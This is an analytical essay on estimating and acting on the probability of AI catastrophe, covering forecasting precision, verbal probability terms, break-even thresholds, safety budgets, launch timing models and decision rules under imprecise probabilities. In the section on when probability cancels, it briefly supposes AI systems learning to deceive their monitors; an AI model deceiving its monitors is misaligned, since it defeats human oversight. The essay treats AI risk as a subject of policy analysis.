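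Commenting on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests a much wider range for the risk of AI takeover, something like 1% to 40%. (His own estimate is between 1% and 10%.) He thinks the right response anywhere from 1% to 40% is "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development at its fastest stage. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he was disagreeing with, argues that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone and calls for a worldwide halt. MacAskill worries that people who accept that view will neglect easier measures or give up.

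The choice between the two strategies depends at least as much on whether the smaller measures work as on the size of the risk. MacAskill says someone could put the risk at 10% and still believe that only a worldwide halt would reduce it, though he knows nobody who does. Even with a list of everything worth doing, decision-makers would still have to decide how much to spend on each item.

### What rounding cost in a forecasting tournament

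In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker, Mellers, Tetlock and Zeckhauser tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities improve real forecasts. They analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much worse the Brier scores became.

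The bins are based on how US intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a set of probability words such as "unlikely". The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across the questions.

| Forecasters | Seven official words | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
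| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The best forecasters lost the most from coarse categories. Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", but that a scale with too few categories discards the beliefs of the most accurate people.

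Most estimates of AI risk are at the low end of the scale, where rounding affected superforecasters differently from forecasters as a whole. The lowest of the seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14%, so it contains both 1% and 5%. When the researchers rounded superforecasters' forecasts in that bin to its midpoint, about 7%, the median Brier score became 32% worse. For all forecasters, the median Brier score improved by 0.5% and the log score by 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters were probably too confident that unlikely events wouldn't happen, so rounding up reduced their penalty when those events did happen.

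The researchers didn't test bands of 1%, 5% and 15%, which would reduce accuracy less than the bands they tested. Rounding a well-calibrated forecast raises its expected Brier score, a measure of error, by the square of the change in probability. Moving a 1% forecast to 7% therefore adds 0.0036 to an expected score of 0.0099, an increase of over a third. Moving an 8% forecast to 5% adds only 0.0009 to 0.0736, or about 1%.

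The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bins, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Both 6% and 8% would fall in the lowest one. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, warns that such results don't prove finer digits are worthless, because a study can fail to detect a small loss of accuracy from rounding. A superforecaster probably can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, but the last digit still contains some information if the events they put at 42% happen even slightly less often than those they put at 43%. Someone who is torn between 10% and 15% but leans towards 10% may say 12%, and rounding that to 10% hides their doubt.

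Rounding errors can also grow in later calculations. If two steps in a chain each have a probability of 12%, multiplying the probabilities gives 1.44%. Rounding each to 10% first gives 1%, which is almost a third too low.

Lewis's argument assumes that the digits contain some information, and the tournament is weak evidence that this holds for estimates of extinction. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, and the researchers say their data can't show what precision is worth over several years. Forecasters who had practised more, received an hour of training or worked in groups made better use of fine distinctions, whereas education and numeracy made little difference. Precision therefore seems to be partly a skill that people learn by making many forecasts and seeing the results, and nobody gets that feedback on forecasts of extinction. The last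 digit of an extinction estimate could be pure noise, in which case rounding it would lose nothing. The study is good evidence against the general view that expert judgement is too vague for numbers, but it doesn't show how many bands forecasts of extinction need.

### Words and numbers

In ordinary conversation, saying "12.4%" implies a reason for not saying 10%. Experts often avoid numbers because of this. *Communicating Uncertainty* describes experts who feel that stating their uncertainty explicitly "conveys more precision than is warranted". In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it used words because precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific". The worry is plausible, but Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences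 of Probabilistic Precision*, point out that researchers had rarely tested whether precise numbers bias the people who use them.

Words can mislead more seriously. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their report to President Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought people would take "fair" to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

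Official definitions help only if readers know and use them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%, but readers tend to take it to mean 65% to 75%. Definitions also differ between institutions. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20% in US intelligence reports but below 10% in IPCC reports. An intelligence analyst would therefore call AI risks of 6%, 8% and 15% all "very unlikely", while a climate scientist would need a different phrase for 15%.

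Bands with numerical names avoid this problem, but readers can still misjudge what the numbers mean. Lina Khan considered a 15% risk optimistic. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any risk they would call optimistic. They think people without much quantitative training sort very small probabilities into crude groups such as "insignificantly small". If they are right, readers will make their own bands whatever forecasters tell them. A published scale could add comparisons, such as that 15% is slightly less than the chance of rolling a six with one die.

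Bands wouldn't satisfy Gold, because "the 5% band" is based on no more data than "6%". The only difference is that someone who gives a band claims less precision for their judgment.

Speakers can also show their uncertainty without rounding. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people give a range, such as "somewhere between X and Y%". It also quotes Neel Nanda, who refused to give an interviewer a figure because he wasn't particularly confident in it and thought that the habit of asking for quick estimates "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". (He has since said 10% or more.)

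Gregory Lewis prefers to keep the precise figure and add its resilience, meaning how far the speaker expects it to move with more thought or evidence. A forecaster could put the risk from AI at "8%, but I could easily say 3% or 20% after another month's work". This tells readers more than a band does, but it is longer, and newspapers may drop the qualification, just as a headline left out the ">" in Hubinger's ">10%". Resilience therefore suits a written risk assessment better than a remark to a journalist.

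### What happens at the edges

If the boundary between the 5% and 15% bands is 8.8%, a person whose estimate rises from 8.7% to 8.9% moves from the lower band to the higher one. A government that sets its safety budget in proportion to the band's value would then triple the budget, although the person has hardly changed their mind. A developer that could release its model only if the estimate fell in the lower band would also have a strong reason to argue for 8.7%.

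Coarse bands also cause errors when several risks are combined. Suppose ten developers each independently run a 2% risk of catastrophe. Putting each in the 1% band gives a total risk of about 10%, but the actual total is about 18%. Anyone combining risks should therefore start from the unrounded figures.

Bands would be more useful if their edges were at break-even probabilities, where a decision changes, instead of halfway between round numbers. An organisation could also move up a band when its estimate passes 10%, but move back down only when the estimate falls below 7.5%. This gap would stop small changes of opinion from repeatedly reversing a policy, though the response would still jump when the estimate crossed a threshold.

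A possible compromise is to keep the fine-grained estimate private and act on the band. A company's forecasters could record 8%, use it when they combine several risks, and round only at the end, when managers choose between a few options such as releasing a model or holding it back. Lewis would object that the managers should still use the unrounded figure, because it is slightly more accurate in expectation. For a choice between two options, both approaches will usually lead to the same decision if the bands' edges are in sensible places. Lewis is right about budgets, since a company can spend any amount rather than one of three.

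The compromise also makes forecasters harder to hold to account. If they publish only "the 5% band", outsiders can't see whether their estimate has risen from 3% to 8% over a year. Dated private records would at least let the company, or an auditor it trusts, see that change and ask what caused it.

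## When does a decision depend on the probability?

If the best place for a band's edge is where a decision changes, someone has to work out where that is. Take a measure that costs C and removes a fraction r of a risk (its relative risk reduction). The catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Taking the measure costs C and leaves an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The two options are equally good when C = rpL, which gives the break-even probability:

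p* = C/(rL).

A measure is worth its cost if the probability of the harm is above the threshold p*. Otherwise, the money is better spent elsewhere. If a $1 million barrier halves the chance of a flood that would cause $100 million in damage, p* is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2%. Two engineers who put the chance of a flood at 6% and 8% don't need to settle their disagreement before building the barrier, because both estimates are above 2%.

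For human extinction, L is so large that cheap measures break even at tiny probabilities. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, according to the economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose a $1 billion research programme would remove 1% of the risk from AI. If we count only American lives, the programme breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 34,000, so even the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, whose median estimate was 0.1%, should support it.

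They might reply that the programme would remove only a ten-thousandth of the risk. The break-even probability would then be about 0.3%, so the sceptics should reject the programme, and a superforecaster at the 2022 tournament's median of 0.38% should only just accept it. People with estimates of 6% and 8% should accept it in both cases, so whether the research works matters far more here than which of those two estimates is right.

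### Thresholds first

Doctors have a well-developed version of this method. If treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a harm H to one who doesn't, treating is worthwhile when the probability of disease, p, is above H/(B + H). (This is the formula for p*, with H = C and B = rL − C.) *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between, where the test is worth its risks. Doctors can calculate both thresholds before they see the patient, using the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

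Suppose an exercise test would raise a patient's probability of heart disease to 98% if the result were abnormal and lower it to 76% if it were normal. A doctor who would treat the patient even at 76% does not need the test to decide whether to treat.

Aryeh Englander, who works on modelling the risks from advanced AI, recommends the same order of work for p(doom). The analyst first finds the thresholds, which are the probabilities at which a decision would change, and then uses models, data and expert judgement to get a rough range for the risk. If the whole range lies between two thresholds, the analysis can stop. If the range includes a threshold and the decision is important enough to justify more work, the analyst splits the problem into parts, as Carlsmith did, and checks whether knowing more about each part could change the decision. Economists can then answer the economic questions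 and machine-learning researchers the technical ones.

Englander admits that finding the thresholds is harder than it sounds, because it requires measuring the harms of delay, the benefits of AI and the loss of humanity's future on a single scale. Most people who argue publicly about p(doom) skip this step.

### When the probability cancels

Some decisions don't depend on the probability. Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on one of two safeguards against the same risk. Better security would remove 1% of the risk, and better monitoring would remove 2%. If p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause, the expected benefits are 0.01pL and 0.02pL. Monitoring is twice as good whatever p and L are, so a manager who puts the risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% should make the same choice.

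The result also holds when the company divides the budget between safeguards with diminishing returns. The same spending plan leaves the smallest fraction of the risk whatever p(doom) is. A safety team with limited staff can therefore decide what to build next by comparing relative risk reduction per unit of staff time, without estimating p(doom).

If one safeguard protects against terrorists who misuse AI and the other against AI that escapes control, the team has to know how the two dangers compare, though still not their total. People who disagree about p also often disagree about r for the same reasons. Someone who puts p at 90% may believe that AI systems will learn to deceive their monitors, which would make monitoring nearly useless. An apparent dispute over the level of risk is then a dispute about which safeguards work.

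A decision can also be made without knowing the level of risk if someone knows how many percentage points a project would remove. In explaining why mathematicians might contribute to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, Gowers argued that cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million expected lives.

If the institute spent $100 million and achieved that cut, it would pay about $12 per expected life saved. If it achieved only a thousandth of that cut, it would pay about $12,000, still far below the $10 million per life that US agencies use. So the institute could be worth funding even if the estimate of its effect were far too high and people completely disagreed about the level of risk, but not if its work had no effect or sped up dangerous research.

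### Releasing, adding a safeguard or delaying

The probability of catastrophe affects how the options compare when people trade safety against something else, such as the benefits of releasing a model sooner. In an invented example, a developer counts a catastrophe as 100 units of loss and has three options. If p is the probability of catastrophe when the model is released now, releasing it now has an expected loss of 100p. Using a safeguard adds 1 unit of loss but halves the risk, for an expected loss of 1 + 50p. Delaying adds 4 units but removes nine-tenths of the risk, for an expected loss of 4 + 10p.

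| Probability of catastrophe | Release now | Release with safeguard | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.1 | Release now |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Safeguard |
| 6% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Safeguard |
| 8% | 8.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Delay |
| 15% | 15.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 | Delay |

Releasing now and adding the safeguard are equally good when 100p = 1 + 50p, which is at p = 2%. Adding the safeguard and delaying are equally good when 1 + 50p = 4 + 10p, which is at p = 7.5%. The best option is therefore to release now in the lowest of the three bands, add the safeguard in the middle one, and delay in the highest. A more precise estimate of p matters only near 2% and 7.5%.

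6% and 8% lie on opposite sides of the second threshold, so here the difference changes the choice. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold adds little to the expected loss. If the right figure is 8% and the developer adds the safeguard instead of delaying, the expected loss is 0.2 units higher than if it had delayed. Releasing the model immediately when the right figure is 15% adds 9.5 units, nearly fifty times as much. In general, the developer is most likely to choose the wrong option when the two options are almost equally good.

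A loss of 0.2 units is small only relative to the whole catastrophe, which is set at 100 units. It is as bad as adding 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction, or about 16 million expected deaths. A delay that causes a loss of 4 units is very harmful, as bad as adding four percentage points to that chance.

If the delay cost 0.4 units instead, it would beat both other options at any probability above about 0.44%, and the bands of 1%, 5% and 15% would all lead to the same decision. Smaller changes would also move the upper threshold, from 7.5% to 5% if the delay cost 3 units and to 10% if it cost 5. A developer who doesn't know whether a delay costs 3 units or 5 gains little from learning whether the risk is 6% or 8%.

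### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision would reduce the expected loss. It is zero if the decision would be the same whatever the answer. Suppose the same developer thinks two figures for the risk are equally likely to be right, and could pay for a study that would determine which one is right.

| Possible risks | Best choice without the study | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it | Value of the study |
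|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% or 7% | Safeguard | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 6% or 8% | Safeguard | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| 1% or 15% | Delay | 4.8 | 3.25 | 1.55 |

In the first row, the developer would add the safeguard either way, so the study has no value, even though the higher figure is more than twice the lower one. In the last row, the developer would delay without the study, because the average risk is 8%. With the study, the developer could release the model at once in the safe case, for a loss of 1 unit, and delay in the dangerous case, for a loss of 5.5. The study in the last row is worth over fifteen times as much as one that separates 6% from 8%.

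Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the study in the last row gave the right answer only 80% of the time, a reassuring result would lower the estimate to 3.8%, and the developer would add the safeguard. An alarming result would raise it to 12.2%, and the developer would delay. The study would then be worth about 0.74 units, roughly half as much as a perfect one. These values assume that the developer would act on the result. By this definition, tests are worth nothing to a company that intends to release its model whatever the results.

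### How much to spend

Budgets are the hardest case for coarse estimates, because they can change by any amount. Suppose that spending x on safety reduces the risk from p to pe^(−kx), so that each further dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. The total cost is the spending plus the remaining expected loss:

x + pLe^(−kx).

This is lowest when the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which happens at x = (1/k) ln(kpL). If kpL is below 1, the best amount to spend is zero. Otherwise, the remaining risk is 1/(kL), which doesn't depend on p. So people who agree about k and L should aim for the same final level of risk, however dangerous they think AI is at the start. Their disagreement about p affects only how much they expect to spend to reach that level.

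Now suppose a government plans on a probability p′ when the true figure is p. It spends (1/k) ln(kp′L), and putting that into the total cost shows how much it wastes compared with the best plan:

(1/k)(p/p′ − 1 − ln(p/p′)).

To give k a value, suppose every $7 billion halves the risk, which makes 1/k about $10 billion.

| Mistake | Waste | If $7 billion halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| True risk is five times the estimate | 2.4/k | $24 billion |
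| True risk is a fifth of the estimate | 0.8/k | $8 billion |
| True risk is 1.5 times the estimate | 0.1/k | $1 billion |
| True risk is 8%, estimate is 6% | 0.05/k | $0.5 billion |

The government should spend about $2.9 billion more if the risk is 8% than if it is 6%, but planning on the wrong figure wastes only about $0.5 billion. The waste is small because most of the money left unspent would have bought safety worth only slightly more than it cost. For small errors, the waste grows with the square of the error, so halving an error cuts the waste by about three-quarters. This rule doesn't hold for large errors, where underestimates are worse than overestimates because a government that spends too little leaves people exposed to a risk it could have removed cheaply.

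This partly answers Shulman's argument that budgets need a good estimate of the risk. In this example, a budget in proportion to the risk isn't the best policy. The result would be similar if the risk fell in inverse proportion to spending instead of exponentially. Planning on 6% when the true risk was 8% would then raise the total cost by about 1%, while planning on a fifth of the true risk would raise it by about a third. But both versions assume that somebody knows how much the spending reduces the risk.

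The psychologists Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) described the general pattern, known as a flat maximum, in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. When a person can choose any point on a continuous scale, fairly large departures from the best point usually change the expected result very little. This is a problem for the experiments they were interested in, which pay volunteers for accurate answers, because a volunteer loses almost nothing by answering carelessly. They wrote that researchers had rediscovered the problem "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

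One of their cases was the scoring of probability forecasts, where it takes many questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 6% from one who says 8% because the expected score is so flat near its maximum. The same flatness helps someone setting a budget from a poor estimate, because a budget somewhat above or below the best one does almost as well.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) gives a fuller model of these choices. A planner can use AI to make consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. When the planner stops, consumption stays where it is. Jones starts from the value of a year of life in the United States, about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, they value further consumption less and staying alive more. The planner should therefore keep using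 AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times annual consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the annual risk.

At an annual risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should use the AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction over those 40 years is about one in three. At an annual risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below six, so the planner should stop at once. Jones made up both risk figures, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

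The two results make a weaker case for precision than they appear to, because the best period of use changes gradually with the annual risk, δ. Under the same assumptions it is 1/δ − 60 years, or about seven years when the risk is 1.5%. Stopping immediately at that risk would lower expected wellbeing by only about 0.5%. The serious mistake is to use the AI for 40 years when the annual risk is 2%, which lowers expected wellbeing by a quarter.

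In a second version, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and AI may also halve the death rate. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction the planner should accept.

| What a further doubling of consumption adds | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
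|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last doubling | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones also considered a case where AI makes consumption infinite at once. In the middle row, that raises the limit only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because wellbeing has a ceiling there and people are already fairly close to it. A planner would then accept a 6% risk and refuse an 8% one. But if AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be about 30%, and the planner would accept both. Assumptions about whether AI can extend lives and how much people value getting richer therefore change the limit by much more than the difference between 6% and 8%.

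The model's main weakness is that the planner can't wait for AI to become safer. Jones acknowledges this and writes that it may be best to delay until further work no longer lowers the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) ext extends the model to include pauses and growth without AI. Houlden published a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause is best. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to agree with them.

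### Jones's budget for safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In his model, the risk occurs once, after ten years, and falls with spending much as in the budget example above, except that no amount of spending can remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The calculation counts only people alive now. The last two rows of the table come from putting 6% and 8% into the same equations.

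| Risk of extinction without spending | Best spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 6% | About 34% |
| 8% | About 37% |

On these assumptions, recommended spending is most sensitive to the estimated risk when that risk is low. The break-even risk is about 0.24% over the decade, and spending rises steeply above it. A country should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1%, but nearly a sixth of its income if it is 1%. Risks of 6% and 8% lead to similar, enormous budgets. Those budgets still differ by roughly 3% of GDP, or over $800 billion a year in the United States, but planning for the wrong one of these two risks would waste much less than that.

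Jones compares these shares with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a death rate of about 0.3% gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with the other uncertain quantities. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the simulations.

Those zeros came from low risks and ineffective spending, and nobody has measured how effective spending is. If money were only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the best amount to spend at a 1% risk would be zero. His central figure is also more than $4 trillion a year for the United States, and it is hard to see what anyone would buy with that much. The model is better evidence for spending a little more than for spending 15.8%.

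### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models how long to wait before launching superintelligence, which he compares to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. This is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

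When people can wait, safety work reduces the risk every year, but about one person in 40 dies of other causes first. Bostrom's equations then amount to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and p* is about 19%. If it removes 50%, λ is about 0.69 and p* is about 3.4%. The waiting times below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

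| Risk if launched now | Safety work removes 10% a year | Safety work removes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 5% | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

By the same rule, risks of 6% and 8% both mean launching now if safety work is slow. If it is fast, a 6% risk means waiting about 10 months and an 8% risk about 15. So the difference between the two risks changes the launch date by at most a few months here, while whether to wait at all depends on the speed of safety work.

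Bostrom also modelled a developer who doesn't know the risk but can run safety tests. Across eight scenarios, the tests raised expected benefits by 0.06% to 3.6%. Because the developer could launch early after good results and wait after bad ones, the tests brought the average launch forward by two years in one scenario and delayed it by nearly two in another. Bostrom concludes that such a developer needs a policy for responding to evidence more than it needs a fixed launch date. He also warns that nobody fully controls the timing, and that a badly designed pause could shift the work to less careful developers.

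In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the model counts only people alive today, although he and many others care about future generations. Bostrom says openly that he is setting those generations aside, but the choice has a large effect. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year and future generations together count for nine times as much as everyone now alive, the risk at which to launch falls from about 19% to about 2%. A developer facing a risk of 6% or 8% should then wait for years instead of launching now.

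Even a model that considers more than the people now alive can favour accepting some risk from AGI, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits to deploy it. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of deployment against those other dangers and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Haggstrom also has an objection that does not depend on the weights. He thinks a developer should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's people before launching superintelligence. More of them might agree if the estimate of the risk were low and well supported, but the developer would still need their consent.

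## How should one decide when the probability is only a range?

Jones and Bostrom each tried several levels of risk in their models, but only one at a time. A developer who knows only that the risk is between 1% and 15% has no single number to put in. Several philosophers argue that picking one from the middle would mean claiming knowledge the developer doesn't have. They would keep the whole range and look for a decision rule that works with it.

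A probability range replaces a point estimate with a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee inside one person's head. Each member has a precise probability, such as 1%, 6% or 15%, and the person firmly believes only what all the members agree on. When new evidence arrives, each member revises their own probability by Bayes' rule.

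### Why keep a range?

Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two reasons people may not give an exact probability. They may have one but be unable to identify it precisely, like someone weighing an object on poor scales, or they may have considered the evidence and concluded that it doesn't support any one number. In the second case, Levi thinks an exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", even from a being with superhuman powers of calculation. The statistician Peter Walley and the philosopher James Joyce take a similar view. Joyce calls ranges "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage that Elga (2010) quotes and disputes in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*.

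One argument for ranges is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. With ranges, a person can put the probability of heads at 50% for a coin they have tossed many times and at 0% to 100% for a bent coin they have never seen tossed. Defenders of single numbers reply that both estimates can be 50%, but the first is more resilient, meaning that new evidence would change it less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that resilience captures the difference, but points out that it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the familiar coin.

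Many people prefer known odds. In an experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Levi sees nothing irrational here, because the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds and nobody has to settle on one value for both bets. Others suspect that people are just wary of whoever is offering the bet, and some experiments have found the pattern less common than most accounts suggest.

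Evidence may also move a range without narrowing it. If every member of the committee agrees that some evidence is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, the odds at both ends of the range go up fivefold. A range of 1% to 15% becomes about 5% to 47%. Equally strong reassuring evidence would turn it into 0.2% to 3.4%. In both cases the odds at the top are still about 17 times those at the bottom. A range of 0% to 100% doesn't move at all, so a person who starts with no opinion can never learn anything from evidence. Walley answered that such a range is of little practical use and that people should start with slightly narrower ones.

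Evidence can help someone decide even if it leaves the range wide. In the earlier example, a developer's best choice is to release a model now if the risk is below 2%, add a safeguard if it is between 2% and 7.5%, and delay if it is higher. With a range of 1% to 15%, any of the three could be best. The reassuring evidence brings the top of the range below 7.5%, so delay is no longer the best choice at any probability in the range. The alarming evidence instead raises the bottom above 2%, so releasing the model now is no longer the best choice at any probability in the range.

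### Four ways to choose

Before any such evidence arrives, the developer has to choose while the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The table gives expected losses on a scale where a catastrophe counts as 100. An option's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best option at the same probability.

| Option | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 15% | Greatest regret | Expected loss at 7% |
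|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1.0 | 15.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Release with safeguard | 1.5 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Delay | 4.1 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

The mildest rule excludes an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the range. Each of the three options has the best expected result for at least one probability, so this rule permits them all. Levi calls such options "E-admissible". When several options are E-admissible, he allows people to apply a second test, such as comparing worst cases, but doesn't require it.

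Walley's rule is slightly more permissive than Levi's. It allows an option that is never the best, as long as no single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Suppose the safeguard cost 3 units instead of 1. It would still beat immediate release at risks above 6% and delay at risks below 2.5%, so Walley's rule would allow it. But it would not be the best of the three at any probability, so Levi's rule would exclude it. People often choose a compromise like this because it looks safe whoever turns out to be right.

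A second rule is to minimise the worst expected loss. This favours delay, whose worst expected loss is 5.5 units, compared with 8.5 for the safeguard and 15 for immediate release. The rule uses only the top of the range, so a developer who follows it acts as if the risk were certainly 15%, even if one committee member said 15% and all the others said 1%. The rule has to apply to expected losses rather than outcomes, because the worst outcome is a catastrophe under every option. Including the loss from the precaution itself, that outcome comes to 100 units for immediate release, 101 for the safeguard and 104 for delay, so a developer who minimised the worst outcome would release the model at once.

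Levi (1999) objects to worst-case rules with an example in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*. A person who knows nothing about a claim can take a gamble that gains $55 if the claim is true and loses $45 if it is false, take a second gamble with those outcomes swapped, or do nothing. Whatever the claim's probability, at least one of the gambles has an expected gain of $5 or more. But each gamble has a worst expected result of −$45, so a person who considers only worst cases does nothing, which isn't the best choice at any probability.

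A third rule is to minimise the greatest regret. Here it favours the safeguard, whose greatest regret is 3.0, over delay, whose greatest regret is 3.1. The rule uses both ends of the range, so needless delay counts as a mistake as well as reckless release. But adding an option can change the choice even when the new option isn't chosen. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model for good, with a loss of 5 units and no risk. At 15%, cancelling would now be the best option, which raises the safeguard's greatest regret to 3.5. Delay's stays at 3.1 and cancelling's is 4.0, so the rule now favours delay.

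The last approach is to average the possible risks and use the result as a point estimate. Treating the bands of 1%, 5% and 15% as equally likely gives 7%, which favours the safeguard. This method is the easiest to combine with the rest of a cost-benefit calculation, but it assumes that somebody knows how much weight to give each figure. A developer who doesn't know can weight the risks equally in more than one way. If the developer treats every percentage between 1% and 15% as equally likely, the average is 8% and the developer should delay. If the developer writes the same risks as "1 in X" and treats every X from 100 down to about 7 as equally likely, the average is 2.9% and the safeguard is better.

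The ends of the range matter as much as the choice of rule.

| Range | Least worst expected loss | Least greatest regret | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 7% | Safeguard | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| 1% to 15% | Delay | Safeguard | Delay |
| 1% to 16% | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 0.1% to 25% | Delay | Delay | Delay |

Raising the top of the range from 15% to 16% changes which choice minimises regret. So a developer who uses a range because nobody can distinguish 6% from 8% may still need to know whether it should end at 15% or 16%. The last row uses the medians of the sceptics and the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration. All three rules favour delay in that row, but only because the range includes both groups' medians. A developer who dismissed the concerned group would use a range with a much lower top end, and no decision rule can determine whether that is reasonable.

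### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues that no rule of this kind can work, and that a perfectly rational person would always have exact probabilities. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow is a range from 10% to 80%, and you care only about money. Someone offers you two bets in quick succession, and you know in advance that both are coming.

| Bet | If it rains | If it doesn't |
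|---|---|---|
| A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so it can't make sense to refuse both. Someone with an exact probability would always take at least one, because bet A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But your range extends well to either side of both thresholds, so a permissive rule such as Levi's makes each bet optional. You could refuse A, then refuse B, and give up a certain $5.

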